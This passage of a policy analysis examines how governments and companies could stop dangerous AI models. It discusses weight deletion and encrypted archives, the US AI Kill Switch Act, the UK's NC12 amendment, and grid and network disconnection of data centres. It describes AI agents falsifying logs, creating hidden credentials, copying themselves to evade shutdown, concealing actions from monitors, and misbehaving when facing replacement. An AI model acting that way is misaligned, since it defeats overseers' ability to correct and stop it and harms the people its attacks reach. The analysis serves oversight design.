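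Deletion helps less against a compromised AI system, which may already have copied itself elsewhere. If it hasn't, the operators can usually stop it without deleting anything.

Deleting the weights also does not stop captors from learning what the staff know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people, and that some could be explained in a short conversation. Captors who cannot get the weights may therefore question the engineers, as North Korea questioned the Pueblo's technicians. Denying the asset includes evacuating the staff, as the Dutch found with their oil workers.

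### Keeping a copy

A model that has done serious harm is also evidence. Investigators who have the weights can run the model on an isolated machine, recreate the circumstances and see whether it does the same thing again. They also need its software, instructions and logs, because its behaviour depends on them. A compromised agent may have falsified the logs, as in the Brown University scenario, but a model that repeats the behaviour in front of investigators is harder to explain away. The EP-3's investigators could test their theories on the recovered hardware, which nobody could do at Chonhar. Deletion could also help a company hide its negligence, and an American bill would require developers to preserve weights.

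The other reason to keep a copy is that the alarm may be false. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A company that deleted its last copy by mistake would have to pay for the training again, and hospitals or utilities that relied on the model might wait months for a replacement. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

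Encryption lets an owner deny the weights to a captor without losing them. The owner deletes the key at the captured site and keeps a copy of it somewhere safe, along with an encrypted copy of the weights. This is a form of paralysis, with the key as the essential part.

That archive creates a new target, and the Walker ring showed that one insider with access to keys can be enough to expose secrets. The owner can reduce the risk by splitting the archive's key into five shares, any three of which restore it. If each holder has a 1% chance of betraying the company in a given year, the chance that at least three of the five do so is about 0.001%, compared with 1% for a single holder of the whole key. If each share has a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed, the chance of being unable to restore the model is about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the holders act independently, so they should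 not all work in the same office or answer to the same manager.

This arrangement appears to conflict with RAND's highest security level, which calls for an "irrecoverable key policy" with no alternative way to retrieve a key. The rule is sensible for data centres, where any recovery system would give an intruder another way in. An offline archive that nobody uses day to day can reasonably follow a different rule, provided its key cannot unlock the copies in use.

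Some models may be too dangerous to keep indefinitely. If an archive has a 0.5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of theft over 20 years is nearly 10%. Most of the benefit of keeping the archive comes early, while investigators are still working and customers have no replacement. After that, deleting it may be the better choice, but somebody outside the company should first have to agree that the investigation is finished.

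## Government and company powers to order an AI model stopped

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on 1 July. The department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreign countries and their citizens, probably because Congress had never passed a law for stopping an AI model.

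The withdrawal showed that a government can stop a model through ordinary legal pressure, at least when one company runs the model and is willing to obey. But outsiders have had little information to judge the decision by. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government early access to new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

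On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI had been testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

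Under OpenAI's revised response procedure, staff pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so it also stops if they can't decide. By contrast, the bridge at Vroenhoven on the Albert Canal stayed up for as long as Sergeant Crauwels hesitated. Stopping by default means that nobody needs the courage to act on uncertain evidence.

The rule's drawbacks depend on how well staff can recognise false alarms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company has 200 alarms a year, of which two are real. If staff correctly clear 95% of the false ones in time, they will pause work needlessly about ten times a year. If they also mistake one real alarm in ten for a false one, they will miss a real alarm about once every five years. They could easily miss more, because people who see 99 false alarms for every real one come to expect false ones. A model that can falsify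 its logs, like the agent in the Brown University scenario, could also make a real alarm look false.

Half an hour is a sensible limit for a model that hospitals are using, since a pause could harm patients. It is harder to defend for an internal test, which no customer depends on. In that case C, the harm from a needless pause, is close to zero, so staff could pause first and investigate afterwards.

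### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the government order a model stopped. They cited the June withdrawal and the Hugging Face breach, but a draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

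The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, considering factors such as how developers make their model weights available.

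Those limits would probably leave out the mid-sized firm in the Brown scenario, which is unlikely to earn $500 million from its adapted model. The bill might cover the developer, but the developer has no way to shut down the firm's copy. Unless the Secretary widened the definitions, the law would cover the companies that are easiest to find and already have the most control over their models.

The Secretary would require each company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

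- stop inference
- end all users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graded responses to a credible risk, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. All of these are forms of paralysis, which an owner can undo.

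An order would depend on a "covered incident", and the bill defines four kinds:

1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
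4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary could order a shutdown, or any milder measure, only after deciding that one of these incidents has occurred. That does not always mean waiting for a disaster, since the third and fourth kinds require no damage. But it is an odd rule for the milder measures. The bill has companies prepare for a credible risk, and officials with good but incomplete evidence that a model is about to cause harm should be able to order it slowed down while they find out more.

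The definition also fits a compromised AI system better than a captured data centre. A model run by captors may behave as they intend, and the bill does not make clear whether they would count as its operator. If they obstructed a lawful order to shut the model down, that would be a covered incident, but someone would first need the power to give that order.

### Whether the July breach would have counted

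A covered incident must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test. It also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and one of the two models was not offered to them. The breach might therefore not have triggered the bill, although the sponsors cited it in support.

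OpenAI's lawyers could add that the evaluation prompted the models to attempt advanced exploitation, so the models were arguably pursuing a goal their developer had set. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A test that reaches another company's computers has left that environment, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. This seems the better reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and officials should not have to settle this during an emergency.

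Some exclusion for testing makes sense because developers test whether a model will resist shutdown or hide what it can do, and treating each positive result as an emergency would discourage them from running these tests. The sponsors could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a test affects a system whose owner has not consented, so that the law would still cover cases like July's.

### From the order to the appeal

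The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects civilian networks. Before deciding that an incident has occurred, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. Any measures the Secretary orders must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

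The government may learn of an incident too late to do much about it, because a company would have up to 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. For comparison, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes British plans for a first report of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The company could stop the model itself on the first day, but if it hesitates, the government can overrule it only if it knows about the incident.

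A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the model did), notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work, and reports to Congress. The duty to preserve the weights probably would not stop an owner from deleting the encryption key at a captured site, provided the owner keeps another copy of the weights elsewhere.

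The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that barely falls under the bill, earning $500 million a year from its system, $20 million is about 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could keep the model running, pay the fine and still keep most of its revenue. The Attorney General could ask a court to intervene, and defying a court is far more serious, but going to court takes time. Fines take time too, because the department must first give notice and an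 opportunity for a hearing.

A clause on minor violations creates a larger problem. A company that breaks the law because of a technical defect is not in violation if it fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but it also seems to protect a company whose shutdown switch fails when the Secretary orders it used, as long as the company fixes the switch within the 30 days. The sponsors should exclude the shutdown capability from this clause, since the bill is supposed to ensure that the switch works when ordered.

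In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. It had at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which should help him if he has to reintroduce the bill next year.

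### The British last-resort amendment

British MPs had proposed a different kind of power before either event. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted a new clause for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with help from ControlAI, a campaign group that later also supported the American bill. Eleven other MPs from several parties backed the clause. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel's argument that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

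UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the government make regulations giving a Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of an AI system used in a data centre or of the whole data centre. The American bill targets the company that runs the model instead of the data centre.

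The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life on a large scale. NC12 would apply whether the AI had acted autonomously or a person had directed it, so it would cover captors who used a stolen model to attack the power grid.

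| | H.R. 9917 | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A Secretary of State |
| What the order can stop | A large company's AI system | An AI system in a data centre, or the data centre itself |
| Secure channel for orders | No requirement | Regulations must cover this |
| Exercises | No requirement | Regular emergency exercises |
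| Evidence | Company preserves weights and telemetry | Incident report, with no duty to preserve weights |
| Restart | No conditions | Data centre first takes steps to prevent a recurrence |
| Report to the legislature | To Congress, with no deadline | To Parliament within seven days, followed by a debate |
| Courts | Appeals court in Washington | High Court, which can award compensation |
| If the company resists | Fines and a civil lawsuit | Criminal offence, and officials may close the premises and turn systems off |

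NC12 is much better on preparation. It covers making sure the order gets through, having staff practise carrying it out, and checking the data centre before it reopens. But all of this depended on regulations that the clause would have allowed, but not required, ministers to make.

Officials must tell an operator about its right to go to the High Court only after they have used their enforcement powers, which they may do when they suspect an offence. An operator that obeys the first order gets no such notice, and the clause offers it no obvious route to compensation, though it could still challenge the minister under general law. Even so, a company that cooperates should not be worse off than one that makes officials come in and turn off the machines.

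### The government's refusal and its own powers

The Commons finished its main work on the bill on 16 June without voting on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records three votes that day, all on other changes. One, on reducing reliance on foreign technology, failed by 77 votes to 255.

The idea came back in the House of Lords in early September, when a committee was examining the bill. Peers wanted the government to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, which they saw as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Baroness Kidron had also proposed an amendment to bring smaller data centres under the bill, whatever their electrical capacity, if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, 2026, *RUNNING LIST OF ALL AMENDMENTS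 IN GRAND COMMITTEE*). This matters for any shutdown power because a dangerous model may not need a large data centre to run.

On 11 September the government rejected the proposal. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The main reason, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere or another country developed one.

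In late August the same government had already proposed letting ministers order companies in energy, water, transport, health and data centres to stop using a supplier's products on national security grounds, or to disable or remove equipment already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that ministers could keep the supplier's name secret and forbid the company to discuss the order, and would not have to send the supplier a copy. If an AI service counts as a supplier's product, which seems likely, a minister could make a hospital stop using a model but not make a data centre stop running it. On 4 September Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

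On 19 October the government introduced its own AI amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's purpose is to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026) interprets it more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse, and that a foreign developer could come under the law because a British energy company used its model.

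Smith objects that Parliament had only about a day to examine this power. She also worries that developers will keep their best models out of Britain, and cites research that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Those delays predate these powers, so they can't show what effect the powers would have. But her complaint about scrutiny is fair, since the government added a broad power at the last stage where Parliament could make substantial changes.

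MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December. A last-resort power like NC12 is unlikely to become law through this bill, because the government opposes it and the bill is almost finished.

### Giving and carrying out the order

In both proposals, a single senior official gives the order, much as one commander holds the firing authority for a reserved demolition. Neither names a deputy to act if that official cannot be reached, although a serious cyberattack could cut off a minister as completely as the bombing of Lanaken cut off the Belgian bridges. The company is a partial safeguard because it can stop its own model without waiting for the government. But the government will rely largely on the company's evidence, so a model that deceives the company will probably deceive the Secretary too.

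A shutdown law could include something like an army's emergency firing orders for use when contact is lost. The Secretary and each company could agree beforehand that the company will suspend a model if specified events occur and it cannot reach the department within, say, 20 minutes. The company already has the right to do this, but a written condition would make the decision easier for a night-shift manager who fears losing the company millions.

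Someone could also forge the order. An attacker who wanted to disable the AI systems used in hospitals might find it easier to forge a convincing order from the Department of Homeland Security than to attack the hospitals. Fines of $20 million a day give the company good reason to obey first and check later. The Germans who walked onto the bridge at Gennep dressed as Dutch police relied on much the same instinct. A forged cancellation of a real order could be even worse, because it might lead the company to restart a dangerous model.

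NC12 would have required a secure channel, but H.R. 9917 has nothing equivalent. The department could add one cheaply, with code words agreed in advance and a second person to call back on a known number. Ordinary email would not be good enough. In a British survey for Exclaimer, which sells email services and so has an interest in the result, 46% of adults said they had wondered whether a message they received was genuine.

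Company employees would carry out the order under either proposal, as they would have under the oil denial plan for the Middle East. The legal position is much better this time because the government can require American companies to prepare openly at home. In Saudi Arabia it needed secrecy and had no power to requisition anything. But the oil companies also asked who would pay, and H.R. 9917 offers no compensation for a mistaken order and no protection if customers sue over the interruption. A company that expects to bear those losses will look for reasons to delay.

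Employees may also refuse an order, justified or not, as many German managers did in 1945. The American bill relies on fines and courts to overcome refusal. British officials could have entered and turned off the machines, which is a better backup in principle because it does not need the staff's consent. They would still have needed people who knew how to do it, and cutting the power to a data centre is also difficult.

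The American bill's most serious weakness is that it does not require drills, although companies would have to maintain the ability to shut a model down and the department would publish voluntary standards. The crew of the EP-3 at Hainan had a written destruction plan aboard and didn't open it. A company could probably practise a shutdown on one region's servers at a quiet hour, or on a copy of the system, without interrupting most customers. It would learn how long the shutdown takes and which services fail when the model stops, which are hard to estimate from a document.

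### Abuse, dependent services and models abroad

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. H.R. 9917 would make this fairly easy, because its definition of an incident includes a model concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism, even if this causes no harm. Advanced models are complicated enough that officials who looked for such behaviour could probably find it. To contest the order, the company would have to ask the Secretary, who gave it, to reconsider. The Secretary would have seven days to reply, and a company earning $10 billion a year from the system could lose about $190 million in that time.

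The bill's supporters can point out that the government forced a withdrawal in June without it. The bill, by contrast, provides a stated legal test, a report to Congress and a specified court. But it would not limit export controls, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could use them instead, as officials did in June.

Narrowing the grounds for every order would reduce abuse but also make it harder to respond early. A better approach would require stronger evidence for more damaging measures. Officials should act when the probability of a real threat reaches C / (C + L), where C is the harm the measure would do and L is the loss from failing to stop a real threat. Suppose L is 99. If briefly slowing a model would do a harm of 1, officials should act at a probability of 1%. If a complete shutdown would do a harm of 50, because much of the country uses the model, they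 should wait until the probability is about 34%. NC12's single test of "reasonable likelihood" would probably delay the brief slowdown too long. H.R. 9917 calls for proportionate action, but it requires the same finding that an incident has occurred for both measures.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises another objection, that businesses could suddenly lose a system they rely on. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and may require companies to have a backup or an earlier model ready. Having a replacement ready would lower C, so officials could stop a dangerous model sooner, but the bill does not oblige the Secretary to require one. The duty to notify users also begins only after the order, so a hospital might first learn of the order when its software stopped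 working. Closing a whole data centre, as NC12 allowed, would do more harm because unrelated tenants would lose their machines too.

The British government is right that a domestic shutdown power does not remove a model from the world. This is a strong argument against relying on such a power to keep criminals from using a dangerous model, since they could use it from another country. The argument is weaker in the case NC12 was written for, in which an AI system running in a British data centre is attacking British networks. Shutting down that data centre would help even if other copies of the model exist, unless one of them takes over the attack. The government's reasoning also does not explain why it should have no power over the copies within its reach.

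*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related objection, that British firms also need to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models, so an American decision could cut British services off from models they depend on, and a British minister could not order access restored. The United States is better placed to use a shutdown power because several of the leading developers are American, and an order to one of them could cover copies it runs in other countries. Neither government's orders would be useful against a foreign company that ignored them, or against someone running downloaded weights in a place the government could not find.

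## Cutting a data centre's power and network connections

If a company cannot or will not stop a dangerous model, the government could try to cut off the data centre where it runs. In an October 2026 study of this option in the United States, Colgan and colleagues at Brown University concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. A court might eventually order a shutoff, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that an agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. American grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

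### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder that officials would climb as each step failed.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about |
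| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Officials must reach many private firms, and one missed path is enough |
| 6. Disconnect from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

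Cutting the grid connection comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive step. Officials might need it if the developer refuses to act or cannot control the system, or if the system is using the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. They might also need it if people take too long to agree that the system is out of control.

If those four failures were independent accidents with a 10% chance each, all of them would happen together only once in 10,000 cases. But a capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or by breaking into the computers that would carry the order. Colgan and colleagues therefore think a hostile system would try to cause all four at once. They are probably right, so several safeguards that rely on the same staff and network may offer little more protection than one.

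Their illustrative case is the cyber agent that a mid-sized firm runs on leased machines. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Steps 1 to 3 fail because its logs are falsified, it has created extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and the developer doesn't control the firm's copy.

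The data centre operator could still switch off the machines once somebody identified them. But the tenant pays its rent and its records show nothing wrong, so the operator might fear a lawsuit if it acted. A court order would remove that fear. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if companies do not act voluntarily, and they consider grid disconnection a weak backstop at best.

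They chose a moderately dangerous agent because officials facing the end of civilisation might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The five failure modes they identify include legal and institutional uncertainties and two practical problems that would remain even in such an emergency. Officials would have to find the machines, and the site would probably have backup power.

### Batteries and generators

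Engineers design large data centres to keep the computers running when the grid connection is lost. Batteries take over as soon as the grid voltage drops or becomes unstable. They usually last only minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators can typically run for a day or two on fuel stored at the site, and longer if tankers bring more. The changeover is automatic because no employee could react in time.

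Data centres in northern Virginia have left the grid in large numbers three times in recent years. On 22 July 2026 at 07:56, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. The grid's protection worked properly, but data centres sensed the disturbance and switched to their own power. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, the first wave took 2,970 megawatts (MW) of demand off the grid. This raised the voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 MW followed. Demand across the PJM grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or nearly 4%. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls this the largest load transfer PJM has experienced.

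PJM puts the two earlier events, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, at about 1,500 MW each. The chief engineer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, gave 1,800 MW for the 2025 event, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the 2026 event at roughly 3,000 MW. PJM's figure of about 3,800 MW seems more reliable because it matches the measured fall in demand, although the figures for the event's two waves add up to slightly more.

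Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. When 60 data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid in 2024, their demand did not return for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports that several faults in quick succession can leave a site on backup power until someone switches it back by hand.

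If a utility deliberately disconnected a data centre, its backup system would respond as it does to an accidental outage. Suppose the agent in the Brown scenario broke into 300 organisations in four weeks, and its data centre has fuel for 48 hours. At the same pace, it could break into about 20 more before the generators stopped. To prevent this, somebody inside would have to switch off the generators too. But an operator willing to do that could switch off only the firm's machines and leave the other tenants' machines running. Cutting the grid connection therefore adds little against a compromised AI system unless the operator is refusing to cooperate and the authorities are ready to enter the building.

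Cutting grid power to a captured data centre would take effect slowly, because backup generators would keep it running. Police could stop fuel deliveries, and the captors would lose the use of the chips when the tanks ran dry after about two days. That is long enough to copy the model weights, so the owner would still need to delete the encryption key. Some AI data centres also have their own gas-fired power plants, so losing grid power might hardly affect them.

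Suddenly disconnecting a large customer can also harm the grid. Power stations briefly produce too much electricity, and the rise in voltage and frequency can damage equipment or cause further faults. In July 2026 PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes NERC allows. Disconnecting a single site should therefore be manageable, especially if the grid operator knows in advance, but disconnecting dozens at once without warning would be riskier.

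NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warned grid operators that data centres could disconnect in large numbers even when the grid's protection systems handled a fault correctly. Six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national electricity regulator, ordered NERC to produce its first enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of 2026. Requirements for data centres to stay connected during minor faults should follow in 2027. These would make accidental mass disconnections less likely, but would not give anyone the authority to disconnect a dangerous site.

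### Powers meant for power shortages

Governments and grid operators already have some powers to reduce data centres' demand when electricity is scarce. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the US Energy Department issued emergency authorisations for the grid operator PJM six times between May and July 2026. During a heat wave, it also let Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from Montana to Louisiana, push data centres onto their backup generators. These orders would not stop an AI model, because they are meant to free up electricity for other customers and can do so while every computer keeps running.

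Texas has come closer to installing an off switch. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires data centres and other large, non-critical consumers to accept power cuts during "firm load shed", according to Utility Dive. Firm load shed happens when the grid operator has to cut customers off to prevent a wider collapse. The rule covers sites that connect to high-voltage transmission lines after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*. Before connecting, a site must have equipment that lets ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, curtail its demand directly (Bracewell, 2025).

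Installing equipment to disconnect a data centre beforehand saves time in a crisis, much as the Swiss army saved time by keeping explosives in its bridges. Texas law currently provides for using this equipment only during electricity shortages, though legislators could add dangerous AI systems to the grounds. The law also exempts older sites and those on lower-voltage lines, and it requires the utility to confer with the customer where feasible. Conferring is sensible during a shortage, but in an AI emergency it could warn the captors or the compromised system. Even if ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, cut the supply, the data centre's backup generators would still start.

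An intruder who gained control of the switch could also disconnect many data centres at once, perhaps causing a disturbance like Virginia's. In the Brown scenario, the agent had already broken into utilities, so it might be able to interfere with the controls officials wanted to use against it.

Under a milder plan from PJM, new data centres could have joined the grid without bringing new power supplies if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC found in October that the curtailment plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. In November PJM filed a new proposal to study large customers and new power stations together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators proposed rules on flexible demand and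 on customers who bring their own supply, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). These reforms cover connecting data centres to the grid and do not address how to stop dangerous AI systems running in them.

The October decision illustrates the legal uncertainty that Colgan and colleagues describe, although it concerned PJM's own rules and does not settle what the Energy Department or a court could do in an emergency. American states regulate the supply of electricity to local customers, while federal regulators oversee the interstate grid. If it is unclear who may disconnect a customer that has agreed to be cut off during a shortage, it will be harder to settle who may disconnect one that objects when there is no shortage.

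Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and don't deal enough with how to carry out the decision. The criticism fits the American H.R. 9917 better than Britain's NC12, which would have let officials enter a data centre and turn systems off.

### Cutting the network instead

Disconnecting the network leaves the machines running but stops them from communicating with anyone outside. This works even if the site has backup power, and investigators can examine the model as it runs. If an agent does harm by breaking into other people's computers, isolation achieves most of what a shutdown would. The owner can reconnect the site within minutes if the alarm was false.

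Blocking every network route is difficult because a large data centre may have connections through many carriers. Colgan and colleagues judge the legal powers to compel those carriers ill-suited, untested, or both. If a building has six connections and officials have a 95% chance of blocking each one in time, they have a 26% chance of missing at least one. A colocation operator could cut the firm off more reliably by disconnecting its machines inside the building. This would also spare the other tenants, but it requires the operator's cooperation.

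The network matters even more when a hostile party has captured the site. At 10 gigabits a second, a two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy to another location, so the owner has less than half an hour to cut the network, compared with perhaps two days before the generators run out. Captors could still carry drives out of the building, but that takes longer and gives the police a chance to intercept them.

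### What sudden loss does to other users

Many public services can depend on one data centre, as a fire in South Korea showed in 2025. On 26 September a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries from the backup power system. By the government's first count, the fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them after the cooling failed. People lost access to the government's main online portal, mobile identity cards and post-office banking.

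The interior ministry later raised the number of affected systems to 709. Two weeks after the fire only about 30% were working again, and it took until mid-November to restore nearly all of them. An online drive containing 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files had no outside copy, so the files were lost.

Most of the systems were undamaged when staff turned them off, but many remained unavailable for weeks, probably because they shared cooling, network equipment and software with systems that had burned. Shutting down an intact data centre would normally do less harm, so the harm from the fire is roughly an upper limit for a careful shutdown. Officials would still need to know which services depended on each other before ordering one.

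On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails, but the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. They disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

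Amazon had planned for zones to fail separately, but one war caused two of them to fail. Customers with up-to-date copies in Europe or Asia fared much better. Keeping copies in other regions would also let an AI service survive the loss of a data centre. A hospital that relies on the service would benefit, but officials would find it harder to stop the model.

Officials therefore have to allow for the chance that a shutdown hurts other tenants without stopping the model. Let s be the probability that the measure works when the threat is real. It then prevents an average loss of sL instead of L, so the threshold for acting rises to

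p* = C / (C + sL).

Suppose L is 99 and disconnecting a whole building causes a harm of 10. If disconnection always works, officials should act once they think the probability of a real threat exceeds about 9%. If backup power and other copies reduce its chance of success to 10%, they should wait until the probability is about 50%. Switching off only the suspect machines might cause a harm of 1 and work half the time. This lowers the threshold to 2%, so it would usually be the better first step.

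### Copies running elsewhere

The largest weakness in any plan to cut off a data centre is that the AI system may by then also exist elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that the strongest systems already run across many computers, so there is no single place to switch them off.

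How easily an agent can move depends on what has to move with it. The program that directs an agent may be small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, while the model it calls runs in the developer's data centre. The developer could stop such an agent by closing the accounts it uses to reach the model, whereas chasing the program from device to device would be hopeless. If the agent has also taken the model's weights, closing those accounts would not stop it. But running a large model requires terabytes of storage and specialised chips, which someone has to own or rent, so cloud providers could look for unexplained rentals and stolen accounts.

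The authorities have to act before the agent finishes moving to another site. If copying the weights and setting up the new site takes six hours, an operator who switches off the machines within one hour may prevent the move. A court order that takes two days will probably shut down a site the agent no longer needs. Officials who cut power to the old site without finding the new one might be worse off, because they could lose the logs showing where the agent went.

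Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, to leave an AI fewer systems to attack. Societies would have to make that investment before an incident, because replacing vulnerable equipment in a country's hospitals and power stations takes time.

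### Measures against a system that has spread worldwide

RAND ran an exercise four times to test how American leaders might respond to such a system. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). They had to work out what the attack meant, discuss the options and make a recommendation to the president.

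The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that wrongly blames China may threaten retaliation when it needs Chinese help to shut down copies of the AI there. One that wrongly blames a rogue AI may turn off its own data centres while a human attacker continues the attack. Participants therefore considered it very important to identify the attacker quickly.

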